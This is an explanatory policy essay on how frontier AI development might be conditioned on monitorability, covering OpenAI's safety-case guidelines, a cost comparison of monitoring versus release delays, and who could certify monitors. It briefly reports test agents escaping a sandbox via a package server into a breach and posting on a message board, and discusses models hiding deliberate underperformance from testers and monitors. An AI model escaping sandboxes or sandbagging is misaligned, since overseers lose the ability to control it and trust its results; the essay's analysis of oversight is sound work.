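Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman published an essay that made his idea part of a wider plan. They propose limiting how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate their safeguards at certain capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what it can observe.

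Altman and Brockman don't say who would judge the evidence, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without it. OpenAI used to be more specific. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman now connects the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, and the accord is not legally enforceable. Still, OpenAI doesn't necessarily oppose enforcement, since Exame reports that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, has called for mandatory national safety rules.

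### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI had already proposed a different kind of condition on 28 September. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a particular context. A case for training a model in a sealed laboratory therefore doesn't justify selling it to the public.

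The tests that led to the Hugging Face breach show how this could work. A safety case for them might have claimed that the agents could not harm anyone outside OpenAI because their sandboxes had no internet access. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, under the guidelines another employee would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument. A good report might have found that the agents could reach the internet through the package server. The reviewers would include the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer could veto the run.

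The case also has to remain true. When the company discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it must start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. The alert of 27 June, which led staff to the agents' message board, should have triggered such a plan. The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

However, all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI. The company would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but not the power to stop the training run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

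### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation with invented figures can show when it is worth delaying an AI model's release as well as monitoring it. Suppose that releasing the model without safeguards would cause an expected harm of $10 billion, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Monitoring prevents 60% of the harm and costs $300 million. A three-month review before release prevents 50% and costs $3 billion, mostly in benefits that customers and the developer lose while they wait.

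| Choice | Share of harm remaining | Cost of safeguards | Total if expected harm is 10 | Total if expected harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain release | 100% | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Monitoring only | 40% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| Delay only | 50% | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| Both | 20% | 3.3 | 5.3 | 11.3 |

At an expected harm of 10, monitoring alone is the best choice. At 40, using both monitoring and the review is better. If *H* is the expected harm, monitoring leaves 0.4*H*, and the review removes half of that. Adding the review prevents 0.2*H* of harm at a cost of 3, so it is worthwhile once *H* is above 15.

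OpenAI's own estimate makes the low cost of monitoring plausible. Its monitoring system for agents adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At that rate, $0.3 billion would pay for monitoring $1.5 billion worth of computing, but it would not cover staff or the inconvenience of false refusals.

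The ranking changes if the developer publishes the weights, because its monitoring then prevents nothing. That leaves plain release at 10 and delay at 8. Delay is better, as long as the developer fixes or withholds a model that fails the review.

A review that reveals nothing new is the worst choice, because the wait has no option value. The harm stays at 10 and the wait adds 3, for a total of 13.

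#### If both checks miss the same faults

The figure for using both safeguards assumes that the review catches half of whatever monitoring misses. If the review catches only faults that monitoring would have caught anyway, 40% of the harm remains, and using both costs 7.3 at an expected harm of 10 and 19.3 at 40. No amount of expected harm would then justify adding the delay to monitoring.

For cases in between, let *k* be the share of monitoring's misses that the review catches. Adding the review is worthwhile when *H* is above 7.5/*k*. This threshold is 15 if *k* is a half, 30 if it is a quarter and 75 if it is a tenth.

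The value of *k* could be low for models that are hard to monitor, because a model that hid deliberate underperformance from the testers could later defeat the monitor in the same way. A review would add more if it used methods that don't depend on the model's reasoning, such as further training to bring out skills the model may be hiding.

#### What a monitorability condition adds

Suppose a new design hides so much of a model's reasoning that monitoring prevents only 20% of the harm instead of 60%. At an expected harm of 10, releasing the model with monitoring gives a total of 8.3. If the developer can restore monitoring to 60% by holding the model back for three months, the total falls to 7.3. A model that already passed the test would not have to wait, so its total would stay at 4.3. Sparing such models the wait is the main advantage of a condition over a fixed delay for every model.

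The developer should hold the model for at most four months, though, because each month of delay loses 1 unit of benefit and better monitoring prevents another 4 units of harm. If the expected harm were 40, it should wait up to sixteen months. If a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring took five years to develop, the rule would in effect be a ban, and its supporters would have to justify a ban.

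The model also shows why a developer might not adopt the best policy voluntarily. Suppose the developer pays all the costs of the safeguards but bears only a tenth of the harm. At an expected harm of 40, its total cost is 1.9 with monitoring alone and 4.1 with both safeguards. It would choose monitoring alone, though using both would be better for society by 5.

### An agent that never leaves the company

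If the rule covers only release, a company can use an agent internally for as long as it likes, even if the agent fails the test. Pachocki's limit would cover that agent because the company could not develop it past the limit. But if the agent's new abilities came from reinforcement learning, its base model's perplexity would not change, so the rule would need a second trigger based on what the finished agent can do.

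OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU laws, covers the company's external models but only some of the risks from internal use. Its newer practice is broader. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The company also says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These practices are close to what a good conditional rule would require, but OpenAI can change them.

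A strict limit could also slow down the work needed to meet it, because the strongest agent may be the best tool for developing the new monitor. A law could let staff use an existing agent for that work inside a sealed system, under the best available monitoring. But it should not let a company train a new model past the limit on the promise that the model will help with safety.

### A foreign developer that doesn't agree

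A Chinese company that publishes its weights would be the hardest case. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan needs rivals to accept the same measurements and restrictions. OpenAI said in September that international standards should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but no Chinese developer has to follow OpenAI's recommendation.

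An open-weight model could be easier to measure than a closed one. If the developer publishes the base model, anyone with a suitable test text can calculate its perplexity. Outsiders can also test whether the model's reasoning gives useful warnings. But even if a model is easy to monitor, there may be no one monitoring it.

Passing a monitorability test is therefore not enough for open-weight models. A government could require hosting companies to run a monitor, and require developers under its jurisdiction to show that a model would be acceptably safe without one. It could not impose either condition on a foreign developer outside its jurisdiction. Once that developer released an equivalent model, further delay at home would mainly help prevent accidents inside domestic companies.

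### Who would certify the milestone

Someone has to turn "a successor to CoT monitors" into a test that a model and its monitor can fail. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues including Pachocki, offers a set of tests and a common score as a starting point. But the choice of monitor could decide the result. Suppose the milestone were to catch 90% of the deliberate wrong answers that a model had been told to hide. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed and GPT-6 Astra would have failed when the monitor read only the reasoning. Both would have failed with the first layer of production monitoring. A certifier should therefore test the monitoring system that the company will use.

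The test would also need enough cases. A monitor that catches only 90% of planted faults would have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. So if a monitor caught all 29, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90% of faults like those in the test. The certifier would have to keep the cases secret and mix them with harmless ones.

In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, which concerns models that reason in internal numbers instead of text, one contributor suggests a rule that doesn't name a fixed technology. Developers could scale up only while the monitor remains stronger than the model it watches. A blocked company would have something specific to do, since it could improve its monitor or undo the change that made the model harder to read. Someone would still have to decide what "stronger" means, because a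 monitor could be worse than the model at mathematics but better at spotting theft.

OpenAI's senior reviewers could run such tests quickly, but they would be deciding whether their own employer could proceed. Rival developers have the skill and a reason to look hard for faults, but they would gain from failing a competitor's model, and the competitor would be reluctant to show them its designs. Nonprofits are better placed. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its work on ways to measure how well automated monitors perform. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of how each design affects monitoring, which any certifier would need. Neither organisation can demand that evidence or stop a company that withholds it.

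The most workable arrangement would probably be for independent testers such as nonprofits to run the tests, with public money and guaranteed access, and for a government body such as CAISI to certify the results. Congress would have to give that body the power to enforce the limit. Until then, developers could publish the milestone and let outsiders try to show that they had not met it, but each company would still decide for itself whether to go ahead.
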